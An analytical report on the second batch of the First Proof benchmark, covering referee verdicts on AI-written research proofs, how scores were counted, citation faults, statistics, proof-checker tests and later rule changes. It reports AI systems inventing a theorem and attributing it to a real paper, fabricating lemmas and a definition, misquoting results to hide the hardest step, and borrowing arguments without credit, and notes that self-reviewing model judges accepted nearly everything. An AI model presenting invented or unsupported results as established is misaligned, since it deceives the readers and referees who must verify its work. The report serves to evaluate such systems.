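Problem 3 caused a different difficulty because even its contributors could not answer it in full. The problem is to find every probability p at which a weighted sum of coin flips reaches its average with probability at least p. ProofCouncil's answer, 3A, correctly ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that this holds for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k, where k is a whole number of at least 6.

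If k is even, 2/k simplifies to the form 1/m, which earlier work had covered, so the new cases are 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on. ProofCouncil had no answer for all the other values below 1/3. The three referees nevertheless recommended minor revisions, and the editors agreed. They judged the mathematics correct and new, and listed missing citations and the missed link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture as the weaknesses.

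The four definitions don't explain how a partial answer can pass. The editors rejected ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4, although it was also partial, also made progress beyond the literature, and included a plain statement that the main result was not proved. The outcomes probably differed because Larry Guth had a complete proof of Problem 4, while no complete answer to Problem 3 existed. If so, the referees judged 3A against what people could prove at the time instead of against the question.

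That seems fair to ProofCouncil, since everyone else had left the same part open. But it means this pass differs in kind from the other sixteen. Problem 3 counts as one of the seven solved problems only because of 3A. If a pass had required a complete answer, only six would have counted as solved.

Partial results did not pass automatically. Both referees recommended rejecting Momus's answer to Problem 3, which proved the inequality for p = 1/k by repeating a published argument without credit. The answer also conjectured that p = 0 is the only other value that works, which ProofCouncil's result for p = 2/7 refutes.

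### Errors that took a specialist to find

Some of the errors were easy to catch. The first page of Momus's answer to Problem 4 contains two inequalities about boxes of any size. A referee noticed that multiplying every side length by c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so each inequality fails at some scale. In Guth's correct statement, both sides grow at the same rate.

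In 4C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem, the model relied on a theorem it had invented, which it labelled a "Quoted Theorem" and attributed to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. It then validly deduced the result in a few easy steps, so a reader who trusted the reference would not have found the error. All three referees noticed it, and one observed that the model had "trivially deduced the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

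The model also supported its answer to Problem 3 with two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. The referees recognised that weakening the strict inequality in one of them to "at least" would give a form of Csóka's conjecture, an open problem they thought was probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The UCLA harness relied on a similar comparison, and its referees constructed an explicit counterexample. In both cases the rest of the argument was straightforward, so the whole difficulty of the problem was in a step the systems had presented as known.

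Problem 10 was to prove that certain operator algebras are "properly proximal". In 10D, Momus made up a meaning for this term and cited a paper written before anyone had defined it for algebras this general. A referee concluded that the proof's strategy was unrelated to the problem. To spot the made-up definition, a reader has to know both the correct one and roughly when it appeared in the literature.

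The subtlest error was in 5C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the problem on the heat equation with random noise. The model correctly showed that a long-run equilibrium exists. To show that there is only one, it used a theorem about where the process can go from a given starting state. It quoted the theorem as applying to every starting state, but the theorem may fail for a set of states that has probability zero in the known equilibrium.

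A simpler process shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose there are two rooms, and a particle moves at random but can never leave the room it starts in. Each room has its own equilibrium. In the first room's equilibrium, the particle has probability zero of being in the second room. A theorem about almost every starting state, as measured by that equilibrium, may therefore fail for every starting state in the second room. A second equilibrium can consist entirely of such exceptional states, and a proof of uniqueness has to rule this out.

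The model's answer described the claim about every starting state as the "key point" of its proof. The proof assumed the hardest part of the problem because it misquoted the theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

### What was wrong with the citations

All the systems had instructions to cite their sources carefully, according to Moskowitz. For each submission, Abouzaid and colleagues list where the referees found that a relevant work was missing or that a citation was wrong, did not support the claim or was invented. At least 24 of the 39 submissions had such faults, counting 4C's invented theorem.

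| Fault | Submissions | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations only | 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A, 3D, 5A, 5B, 5D, 6C, 9A | 8 of 11 |
| Wrong citations only | 2C, 3B, 3C, 4C, 8A, 8C, 10A, 10C, 10D | 1 of 9 |
| Both | 5C, 9B, 9C, 9D | 2 of 4 |

Most submissions that only left out citations passed, while almost all that only gave wrong ones failed. A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't say where the ideas came from, but a wrong citation often took the place of an argument that the system could not supply, as in 4C, 8A and 10C. The references at the difficult steps are therefore a good place to start checking an AI's proof.

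Missing citations also varied in seriousness. In 5A, which received the top grade, ProofCouncil should have cited a paper on the stochastic sewing lemma where it used the lemma. In 9A, it listed the right papers in the bibliography but never referred to them in the text, where it called recent results "standard". This made the proof harder to check. Both faults are much less serious than using Schwartz's argument without acknowledgement in 2A, although the list puts all three in the same category.

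Momus had the fewest flagged submissions, with four. This is no sign of better scholarship, because a system that cites very little gives referees fewer references to fault. Momus's answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography and only one citation, which was to the wrong paper.

### How independent the judgements were

Contributors who suggest referees for their own problem may choose friends or people who share their view of how it should be solved, and they might prefer that a machine not solve it. But many of these fields are small, and contributors know best who can read a proof in them. The referees did not know whose work they were grading, and they gave the top grade to 5A, whose method differed from the contributors'. Most rejections rest on specific faults that other specialists can check, such as a false lemma or a reference to a theorem that does not exist.

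Schwartz, who set Problem 2, appears to have refereed it as well. In one report on 2B, the referee complains that two older papers on Möbius bands are in the bibliography and that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper is Schwartz's, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the referee's identity can be deduced.

A journal would not normally ask someone to judge work that had copied theirs without credit. But Schwartz was better placed than anyone to recognise his own labels and steps. All three submissions that adapted his argument passed, so the verdicts show no sign that the lack of credit influenced his view of the mathematics. Still, the referee was easy to identify, and the editors could have asked a contributor for advice without also counting them as a referee.

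Referees also compared different answers to the same problem. On Problem 7, one ranked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer among the "top two well-written ones". In a report on 1B, a referee referred back to their own review of a similar submission. Such comparisons can distort a grade, since a mediocre proof looks better beside bad ones. They can also help a referee who has found a false lemma in one answer check for it in the next.

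The verdicts on a single problem are not independent. Submissions 1B and 1C used similar arguments, as did 3B and 3C, and the same small group of referees judged both submissions in each pair. If the referees had misjudged the shared argument, they would probably have made the same mistake twice. Assigning different referees to each submission would have avoided this, but First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find even three referees per problem.

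Under the rules, referees could ask each other mathematical questions only for clarification and had to make their own judgements. On 8A they evidently went further, debating the grade and working together on the missing step. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the referees as independent, but the three discussed this proof for two days. That made them less independent than if each had read it alone, so their agreement should count for somewhat less.

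According to the editors' summaries, the referees disagreed about the grade of only two submissions, 1A and 8A, and neither disagreement was about whether the proof passed. In February, the experts who judged Aletheia's proof had split five to two on whether it was good enough. The sharper test for minor revisions, the conversations, or both may explain the greater agreement.

Speed is a greater concern. Scientific American notes that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Much of that time is usually waiting, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, a referee with four submissions could have up to 48 pages of dense, unfamiliar mathematics to read in two days, and quick opinions in February had been wrong in both directions.

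Haste is more likely to have affected the passes than the rejections. A referee generally had to point to a definite fault to reject a proof, whereas passing one meant reading every step and finding nothing seriously wrong, and a tired reader can miss an error like the one in 5C. First Proof reduced this risk by using at least two referees and by publishing everything, so specialists could keep checking the proofs after 10 June. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician who runs a Carnegie Mellon institute for computer-assisted mathematical reasoning, told Castelvecchi that the second batch was more controlled and systematic than the first. Although his institute was about to host First Proof's public discussion forum, his comparison with the first batch, in February, is hard to dispute.

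### The labour of checking

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some of the correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI's answer is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Part of the difficulty is that the systems put detail in the wrong places. A human author usually passes quickly over routine steps and slows down at the hard ones, which shows the reader where to concentrate. Nikhil Srivastava described an unusual "texture" in the AI proofs, with many citations for routine steps and less detail at the most difficult points. In 9B, the UCLA harness justified a step by noting that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In 1B, it proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, and the referees sometimes lost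 the train of thought. By contrast, the decisive step in 8C got one vague paragraph.

The systems also left out explanations that help a reader see why an argument should work. A referee wrote that 6C followed the strategy of the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In 7C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro computed the homology of a shape, a measure of its holes, without saying which of several standard methods it used. The only clue was the word "cellular" near the end. No system drew a figure for Problem 2 or Problem 7, where mathematicians would expect one. In 1A, the summary of the strategy was misleading at best, although the proof was correct.

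Both 6C and 7C received the top grade, so even an essentially flawless proof could take a lot of work to read. The four grades record whether a proof is correct or how much repair it needs, but not how long a specialist took to check it.

If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 proofs, or about a day and a half per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had taken an average of about 39 minutes to write each answer, at a cost of about $12.

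## How the verdicts became a score of six or seven out of ten

A submission in the second batch passed if its verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions", and a system's score is the number of its submissions that passed. The table lists the verdicts that Abouzaid and colleagues published on 10 June.

| Problem | A, ProofCouncil | B, UCLA harness | C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | D, Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
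| 1, computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2, discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3, discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4, metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5, stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6, lattice theory | No submission | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7, combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
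| 8, matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9, algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

The editors rated five submissions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. The 17 submissions that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions passed. They cover seven problems, all except 4, 8 and 10.

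No single system solved seven problems. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that shares nine authors with the UCLA harness and discloses this, warns against reading the combined total as a 70% score for any one system. A mathematician could have covered all seven by running both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. But specialists had to check the 19 answers these two systems returned to find the 11 that passed.

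The three systems built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all passed Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, and none passed 4, 8 or 10. Their results differ only on Problems 3, 5 and 6. ProofCouncil has no verdict on Problem 6 because OpenAI's service failed during the run, so ProofCouncil's lead over the other two depends on Problems 3 and 5.

Later runs suggest that Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9 were the easy ones for AI. After the answers were public, Jiang and colleagues compared their harness, Ansatz, with three other set-ups. By a standard that relied on AI models as judges, Plain passed four problems, Codex six and Danus seven. Plain passed exactly these four problems, and the other set-ups passed them too.

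### Where "six or seven" comes from

Published accounts of the June run put ProofCouncil's passes at six, at seven, or at six or seven. The figure of seven for June is implicit in a press release of 14 October, in which First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's model seven, each two more than in the previous batch.

| Source | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
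|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in Abouzaid and colleagues | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Schmitt and colleagues, ProofCouncil's developers | 6 of 10, with Problem 6 left out of the analysis | 4 of 9 |
| Castelvecchi, in *Nature* | 6 of 10 | Ranked third, behind UCLA |
| Scientific American | 6 or 7 | 4 to 5 |
| First Proof, October | 7, by subtraction | 5, by subtraction |

Scientific American says it gave ranges because some answers fell close to the boundary for passing, which could explain some of the ranges. The referees considered lowering the grade of ChatGPT's answer to Problem 2 because of a false attribution, and a lower grade would have left ChatGPT with four passes. But moving the boundary would give ProofCouncil a seven only if its answer to Problem 10, which needed major revisions, counted as a pass. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 received the same grade, so passing that answer too would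 raise ChatGPT's score to six.

Problem 6 explains the ranges better. If it is excluded, ProofCouncil has six passes and ChatGPT has four. If it is included and ProofCouncil is credited with a pass, the totals are seven and five. The number of problems that at least one system solved also rises from six to seven, which matches the range in the article. This explanation is an inference, because the article does not mention the failed calls.

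The October figures support the same conclusion. The June verdicts give six and five, and counting major revisions as passes would give seven and six. Of these ways of counting, only crediting ProofCouncil with Problem 6 gives seven and five. The press release does not explain how its figures were calculated. By the published verdicts, ProofCouncil had improved by three problems, though the problem set and scoring were different.

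The editors thought ProofCouncil would have passed Problem 6 because its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, gave an essentially flawless answer, and ProofCouncil's verdict was at least as good as ChatGPT's on every other problem. The UCLA harness, which uses the same model, also got the top grade on Problem 6. Between them, the two harnesses had nine chances to match a pass by ChatGPT without a harness, and they did so every time.

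In the later runs by Jiang and colleagues, however, neither Plain nor a version of Ansatz with the option to ask for strategic advice removed passed Problem 6, so a capable system could evidently miss this proof. ProofCouncil's proof still seems more likely than not to pass, though nobody has seen it.

Six out of ten is the right score for what ProofCouncil delivered. Six out of nine is a fairer measure of its mathematics, and Schmitt and colleagues use it for that purpose, but their headline result is six out of ten. Any report of seven out of ten should note that the seventh pass is hypothetical.

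The verdicts do not support Castelvecchi's ranking of UCLA's system above OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both passed the same five problems, and each had one answer that needed major revisions, but ChatGPT earned two top grades and UCLA's system earned one. Any scoring scheme that gives more points for better grades would put ChatGPT level with UCLA's system or ahead of it.

### Other ways of counting the same verdicts

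The threshold for a pass was reasonable, but others were possible. The next table shows the results for the same 39 submissions under other rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Problems with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Only essentially flawless counts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Major revisions also count | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Problem 3 requires a complete answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
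| Borrowing without credit fails on Problem 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Any citation fault on the editors' list fails | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Problem 6 left out for everyone | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Problem 6 credited to A | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The scores vary a great deal from rule to rule, with ProofCouncil's ranging from two to seven. Its rank is steadier, because no rule in the table puts another system ahead of it, though three produce a tie for first place. One of those three requires a complete answer to Problem 3, which even the contributors did not have. ProofCouncil therefore leads the published count alone only if its partial answer counts, and otherwise ties with two other systems.

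Counting only essentially flawless answers is too strict a test of correctness, because several answers with sound mathematics missed that grade over their citations or writing. Including answers that needed major revisions would pass proofs with missing steps that nobody had supplied, which is too generous. This broader count does help distinguish near misses from complete failures. It adds Problems 8 and 10, on which at least one system had an approach that an expert might complete, and leaves Problem 4 as the only one that no system came close to solving.

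Johannes Schmitt, who led the ProofCouncil team, made a similar distinction after a first look at the three unsolved problems. He told Castelvecchi that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea that closes the last gap in the human solution, and sometimes had the right basic approach but failed to work through all the details. The referees' comments suggest that the systems were missing an idea on Problem 4 and left details unfinished on Problem 10.

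A rejected answer can still contain some progress. Abouzaid and colleagues write in their summary that no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, but in their comments on ProofCouncil's answer they credit it with "non-trivial progress" beyond the existing literature. ChatGPT's answer relied on an invented theorem, yet both answers count the same in the score.

The result for Problem 2 depends on what counts as missing attribution. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness never cited Richard Schwartz's paper, and ChatGPT cited it only for another part of the problem. If a system fails only when it omits the paper, ChatGPT still passes and ties ProofCouncil at five, and Problem 2 still counts as solved. If a system must credit the source of the argument, all three fail and the combined total drops from seven to six. The stricter reading is closer to ordinary academic practice, because readers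 cannot tell whose proof they are reading if the citation is in the wrong place.

Applying that rule to Problem 2 alone would be inconsistent, because the referees also described the missing citations in the UCLA and ChatGPT answers to Problem 1 as egregious. If those answers failed too, ProofCouncil would have five passes and the other two systems three each. Problem 1 would still count as solved, because ProofCouncil's answer did not have this fault.

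Another possible rule is to check only the final answer and ignore the proof. On Problem 5, ChatGPT correctly concluded that the equation has at most one long-run equilibrium, so an answer-only test would have accepted its response despite the faulty argument. The choice of rule can also change how models rank. On *IMProofBench* (2025), an earlier test of research-level proofs, GPT-5 produced complete solutions to 22% of the tasks and Grok-4 to 19%, but Grok-4 scored higher on final answers, with 52% to GPT-5's 42%.

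### ProofCouncil against its own main model

ProofCouncil consists largely of repeated calls to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so comparing the two is the closest the second batch comes to measuring the value of a harness. Of the nine problems on which they can be compared, both passed Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, both failed 4, 8 and 10, and only ProofCouncil passed 3 and 5.

At the hardest point of both those problems, ChatGPT relied on a result that its sources do not support. ProofCouncil avoided this by claiming much less on Problem 3 and by proving the estimate it needed on Problem 5.

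Schmitt and colleagues looked at which parts of the harness had helped. Extra copies of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used as advisers, contributed useful ideas on Problems 3, 5 and 10. Claude helped on Problems 3 and 5, and Gemini supplied analogies for Problem 3 and supported the chosen approach on Problem 5. ProofCouncil therefore had outside advice on both of the problems where it did better. This is consistent with the harness having made the difference, but the advice on Problem 10 did not lead to a pass.

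On the four problems that both systems passed, ProofCouncil generated about four to eight times as many tokens as ChatGPT. It generated about 80 times as many on Problem 3 and about 40 times as many on Problem 5, and passed both where ChatGPT had failed. On Problems 4, 8 and 10 it generated from about 30 to more than 200 times as many, and failed all three. The harness therefore added little where one prompt was enough, but its much longer search succeeded on two of the five problems where one prompt failed.

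The grades don't reflect some smaller differences between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT. On Problem 9, the referees thought ProofCouncil's description of the coefficients was the nicest of the four. On Problem 1, ChatGPT's answer had the best exposition of any system's, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution's.

### How much ten problems can show

Suppose the ten problems were a random draw from a large collection of similar ones, and ProofCouncil would solve a fixed share of that collection. Six passes out of ten are compatible with a wide range of values for that share. A standard way to compute the range is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every success rate for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected one. For an observed rate p from n problems, with z = 1.96, its ends are

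(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Six passes on ten problems (p = 0.6, n = 10) give a 95% Wilson interval of (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The interval is 24% to 76% for five passes and 2% to 40% for Momus's single pass. The intervals for the best and worst systems overlap.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare systems that faced the same problems. A better test uses only the problems on which two systems had different outcomes. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT can be compared on nine problems. They differed on two, and ProofCouncil won both. If the systems were equally good, each difference would be like a coin toss, and one system or the other would win both half the time. ProofCouncil's two wins are therefore very weak evidence that the harness is better.

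If every difference between two systems favours the same one, it takes at least six differences to meet the usual 5% standard. Six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 3% of the time. If ProofCouncil and ChatGPT kept differing on two problems in every nine, always in ProofCouncil's favour, it would take about 27 problems to reach six differences. ProofCouncil and Momus differed on five problems, all in ProofCouncil's favour. Five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so this result falls just short of the standard. The gap between the best and worst systems is probably real, but technical faults affected Momus's run, so some of the gap may not be due to its design.

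These calculations leave out two sources of uncertainty. Each system ran only once, and a second run on the same problems might have produced different proofs. The organisers also chose the problems by hand, so the intervals do not apply to mathematical research in general. This uncertainty does not make the individual verdicts less reliable. For example, ProofCouncil proved uniqueness in Problem 5, whatever its success rate on other problems.

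### "C–" and "Humans outperform AI"

Scientific American put a C– in its headline. On a common American scale, a C– is 70% to 72%, which matches a score of seven out of ten. That seven could be either the combined total of four systems or ProofCouncil's score if the hypothetical pass is counted. ProofCouncil's six verified passes would be a D–, and five out of ten would be an F.

The comparison with a school grade is misleading. A teacher sets an exam on material that the students have covered, so a good student should get nearly everything right. The First Proof organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight, and used only ones that several AI models had failed to solve in April. Easier or harder problems would have changed the letter grade without any change in the systems' ability. The article's description of the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants is more informative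 than its headline.

The headline of Castelvecchi's article, "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test", is harder to defend, because no human took the test. The organisers required each contributor to supply a proof, so apart from Problem 3 the human side had a perfect score before the test began. That score also combined the work of seventeen named contributors, some with further co-authors, each working in their own specialty. There is no reason to think any one of them could have solved all ten problems in 24 hours.

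The same method of selection can produce the opposite headline. Castelvecchi mentions that in May an OpenAI chatbot solved a problem Paul Erdős had set 80 years earlier. On a test of problems chosen because an AI had solved them after mathematicians had failed, AI would get a perfect score and humans would get zero.

Even within the ten problems, people did not always do better than the systems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked on Problem 6 over four to five months, and two of the systems solved it during a test that lasted a few days. Larry Guth's estimate for Problem 4 was two weeks at a third of his working time, or three to four full days, yet all four systems failed on it. On Problem 3, the contributors could prove the inequality for extremely small probabilities and ProofCouncil could prove it for values such as 2/7 and 2/9, so neither result includes the other.

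The verdicts support the narrower conclusion that mathematicians had complete proofs for Problems 4, 8 and 10, and none of the four systems produced one. To find out whether people outperform AI, First Proof would have to give the same problems to specialists who had never seen them, with the same 24 hours and access to the literature, and mix their answers with the systems' before the referees read them.

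Moskowitz's article for Harvard is subheaded "Humans still doing the heavy lifting". This is easier to accept as a description of the work around the test, because people chose the questions, supplied the definitions and checked the answers. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the editors, told Moskowitz that AI had so far shown aptitude only for solving questions, and not for asking them or developing the frameworks needed to answer them. The benchmark tested only proofs, so no score on it could have shown that AI was good at those other tasks. On asking questions, Srivastava instead cited a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good.

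## How the referee reports were reused and the rules revised, June to October 2026

First Proof scheduled an informal public round for 17 June, a week after it published the verdicts. The round would use problems held back from the benchmark. Abouzaid and colleagues planned to start with two and add several more over the following weeks. Anyone could try any AI system on them and discuss the results on a message board run by Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM).

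The organisers asked participants for a complete transcript that specified the human involvement and a record of the tokens or money spent, both of which had often been missing in February. They did not commit to verifying autonomy or correctness. Participants could choose which attempts to post, so the round could not produce a success rate, but it could produce examples of people and models working on a problem together, which the benchmark excludes.

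First Proof now lists the experiment as past. Its October press release reports no findings from the experiment, and the timetable for the third batch has no public round. First Proof changed its rules in the autumn in response to difficulties with the refereed benchmark.

### How often the referees agreed

The editors' summaries mention disagreement about the grades of two submissions. Jiang and colleagues list all 100 individual recommendations in a table, which shows that referees disagreed about nine submissions. The table gives all requests for minor revisions the same grade, whether they concerned citations or mathematics.

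| Referees' recommendations | Submissions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade from every referee | All the others | 30 |
| Different grades, all of them passes | 1A, 1B, 1C, 7A, 7C, 7D | 6 |
| Different grades, all of them failures | 4A, 8A | 2 |
| Some passes and some failures | 7B | 1 |

The referees agreed in 38 of 39 cases on whether a proof should pass. The exception, 7B, was the UCLA harness's correct but badly written answer to Problem 7. One referee recommended major revisions, which would have counted as a failure. The editors passed it under their rule that bad writing alone could not fail a correct proof.

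The list also shows how much discretion the editors had. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's and Momus's answers to Problem 7 received the same three recommendations: one "essentially flawless", one request for minor changes to citations and one for minor mathematical corrections. The editors rated ChatGPT's answer essentially flawless but asked for minor revisions to Momus's. Both answers passed, so the difference did not affect the scores.

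### A test for automatic proof checkers

The referee reports contain specialists' explanations of what is wrong with a proof, and researchers have few such explanations for testing automatic proof checkers. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, including Abouzaid, turned the reports into a test called FirstProofGradingBench. They also assembled 100 research papers with mistakes that the papers' authors later corrected, but this second set gives only the location of each mistake.

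On the advice of First Proof's organisers, the team discarded all the answers from one system because they contained so many errors. Momus is the only system that fits the numbers. Of the other 29 submissions, the team kept only those that every referee had rated essentially flawless or that every referee had said needed major revisions. This left 16 proofs, three correct and 13 flawed. There can be 13 flawed proofs only if rejections count as major revisions, in which case they include every failed answer from the three remaining systems.

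All 13 discarded proofs from these systems had passed, but at least one referee had asked for changes to each. FirstProofGradingBench therefore leaves out the middle of the grading scale. Doing well on it does not show that a checker can tell a small gap from a serious one, the distinction that determined whether a proof passed in June.

Several referees had often reported the same error, so the team used GPT-5.5 to merge their comments. The model received each submission with all its reports and listed every distinct error, with an exact quotation from the proof, a description of the fault and the referees who had raised it. The team checked that each quotation appeared in the proof, which confirms the location but not the description. The merged list contained 24 errors. One listed error is that an answer to Problem 8 gives no calculation or argument for its claim that a certain relation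 reverses direction.

Barkallah and colleagues then compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 as a checker. In the simpler one, the model reads the whole proof and lists the errors it finds. In the other, which they call pseudo-formalization, the model works in stages:

1. It rewrites the proof as separate modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and argument.
2. It checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results the module uses are correct.
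3. It combines the complaints into one list and sets aside trivial ones.

Splitting the proof into short modules helps expose a common error, in which an argument uses a stronger statement than the one proved earlier. The mismatch is easier to see when the earlier conclusion is among a module's premises than when it is several pages away.

Both checkers could search the web, but the team blocked GitHub and First Proof's website, where the referee reports were available. The team also reviewed the sites the models visited. Both checkers first assessed whether the proof addressed the assigned problem, since an AI system may correctly prove something else.

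In a single run, the modular checker found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, and the simpler checker found 54%. Roughly a quarter of each checker's complaints matched nothing on the referees' list. Repeated runs raised the modular checker's figure to 71% but hardly changed the simpler checker's.

With only 24 errors, the difference in a single run is about 16 against 13. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 47% to 82% and 35% to 72%, which are too narrow if errors in the same proof are related. The modular method also did better on the team's two larger collections, so its advantage is probably real, but how large it is on research proofs is uncertain.

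The list of 24 errors may also be incomplete. Barkallah and colleagues count any complaint that isn't on the referees' list as a false alarm. But a referee who had found a fatal error, and had several more proofs to read in two days, had little reason to look for others, so some of the false alarms may be real errors. GPT-5.5 also helped prepare the list and check the proofs, and then decided whether each complaint matched an error on the list.

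Both methods had found about 90% of the errors in proofs of competition problems, even with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so research proofs are evidently harder to check. A program that misses about a third of the errors specialists found could help a referee or warn an author, but passing its check is not enough to establish that a proof is correct.

### Ansatz on the same ten problems

Later claims to have solved all or most of the second batch rely on this kind of automatic approval. Jiang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on the problems from 13 to 17 September. Ten workers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed intermediate results, and a separate verifier using the same model selected which to add to a shared store that the workers could build on.

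The researchers disabled web access, so Ansatz could not look up the published solutions during the run. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 a month after those solutions appeared. That left little time for the solutions to enter the model's training text, though they could still have done so.

In a first pass limited to about six hours per problem, the verifier accepted complete solutions to eight problems. Ansatz solved Problem 4 in a second run, after an operator forced it to consult another copy of the model about strategy. The June rules would not have allowed this intervention. Ansatz spent nearly 27 more hours on Problem 3 and produced 4,102 accepted statements but only a partial answer. Problems 3 and 4 accounted for almost two thirds of the 922 million tokens recorded.

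If all nine accepted solutions are correct, Ansatz solved Problems 4, 8 and 10, on which every system had failed in June. But models made all the judgements. In separate sessions, a model compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers and the referees' comments. This comparison can catch a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question such as Problem 7. It is much less useful on Problems 2, 4, 6 and 10, where the conclusion is given and the task is to prove it. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had reached the required conclusion on Problem 4 from a theorem that did not exist.

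The verifier read the arguments, but a test by Jiang and colleagues shows that the outcome depends heavily on who checks them. In one variant of Ansatz, workers reviewed their own results and rejected only three of 831. A fresh verifier then reread 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, and the researchers withdrew that variant's solution to Problem 5. They had not chosen the 206 at random, so the true error rate may be different. The main run used a separate verifier, but it had the same underlying model as the workers.

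Model judges also systematically give higher scores than human experts do, according to *QEDBench* (2026), a study of university-level proofs. Ansatz's nine solutions are promising candidates for refereeing, but they are not equivalent to June passes, each of which required at least two specialists to read the proof.

### New rules in October

First Proof collected problems for the third batch in August and September and tested five systems between 2 and 5 October. Each system again had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the anonymous answers at ICARM on 8 and 9 October, and First Proof published the results on 14 October.

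The page limit for the human proofs rose from eight to 12. As with the earlier increase from five pages, the organisers were probably responding to stronger models, since the June systems had produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems. The higher limit allows results that need more steps, though long proofs are not always hard to find.

The larger change was to the grading. In June, each referee gave one grade for the whole submission. ProofCouncil's answer to the Möbius band problem, which copied Richard Schwartz's argument without credit, got the same grade of "minor revisions" as answers with much smaller faults. According to First Proof, the October referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. A submission counts as correct if its average correctness score is at least 0.5. Averaging also gives identical sets of marks the same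 result, which did not happen with the June verdicts on Problem 7.

Suppose three referees read a correct proof that takes its main argument from an uncited paper. They might give these marks, which are invented for illustration:

| | Referee 1 | Referee 2 | Referee 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Exposition | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

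The proof counts as correct because its correctness score, 0.83, is above 0.5. As in June, the missing credit does not change the number of problems solved, but the −1 now appears beside the correctness score. Readers who only want to know whether the statement is true can use the correctness score, and anyone hoping to publish the proof can see that it needs more work. Averaging all three scores would give about −0.06, which would hide that the mathematics was right.

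First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to return no answer instead of a wrong one, which would reduce the work of checking. In June, a wrong proof and a missing one both added nothing to a system's score, so there was no reason to hold back a doubtful answer. Of the 39 submissions, 22 failed, and 55 of the 100 referee recommendations concerned those failures.

Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and no answer scores 0. If a system's proof has probability q of being correct, its expected score is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half. A proof with a 40% chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.2, so the system does better to submit nothing. Under the June rules, the same proof would have added 0.4 expected passes, with no penalty if it was wrong.

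But the incentive applies only to the average scores. The headline result is the number of problems with a correctness score of at least 0.5, so a score of −1 is no worse than a score of 0. An entrant who cares mainly about the headline result still has a reason to submit a doubtful proof.

### The October results

| System | Origin | Main model or models | Web search | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
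| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, one prompt per problem | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Open-weight entrant | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

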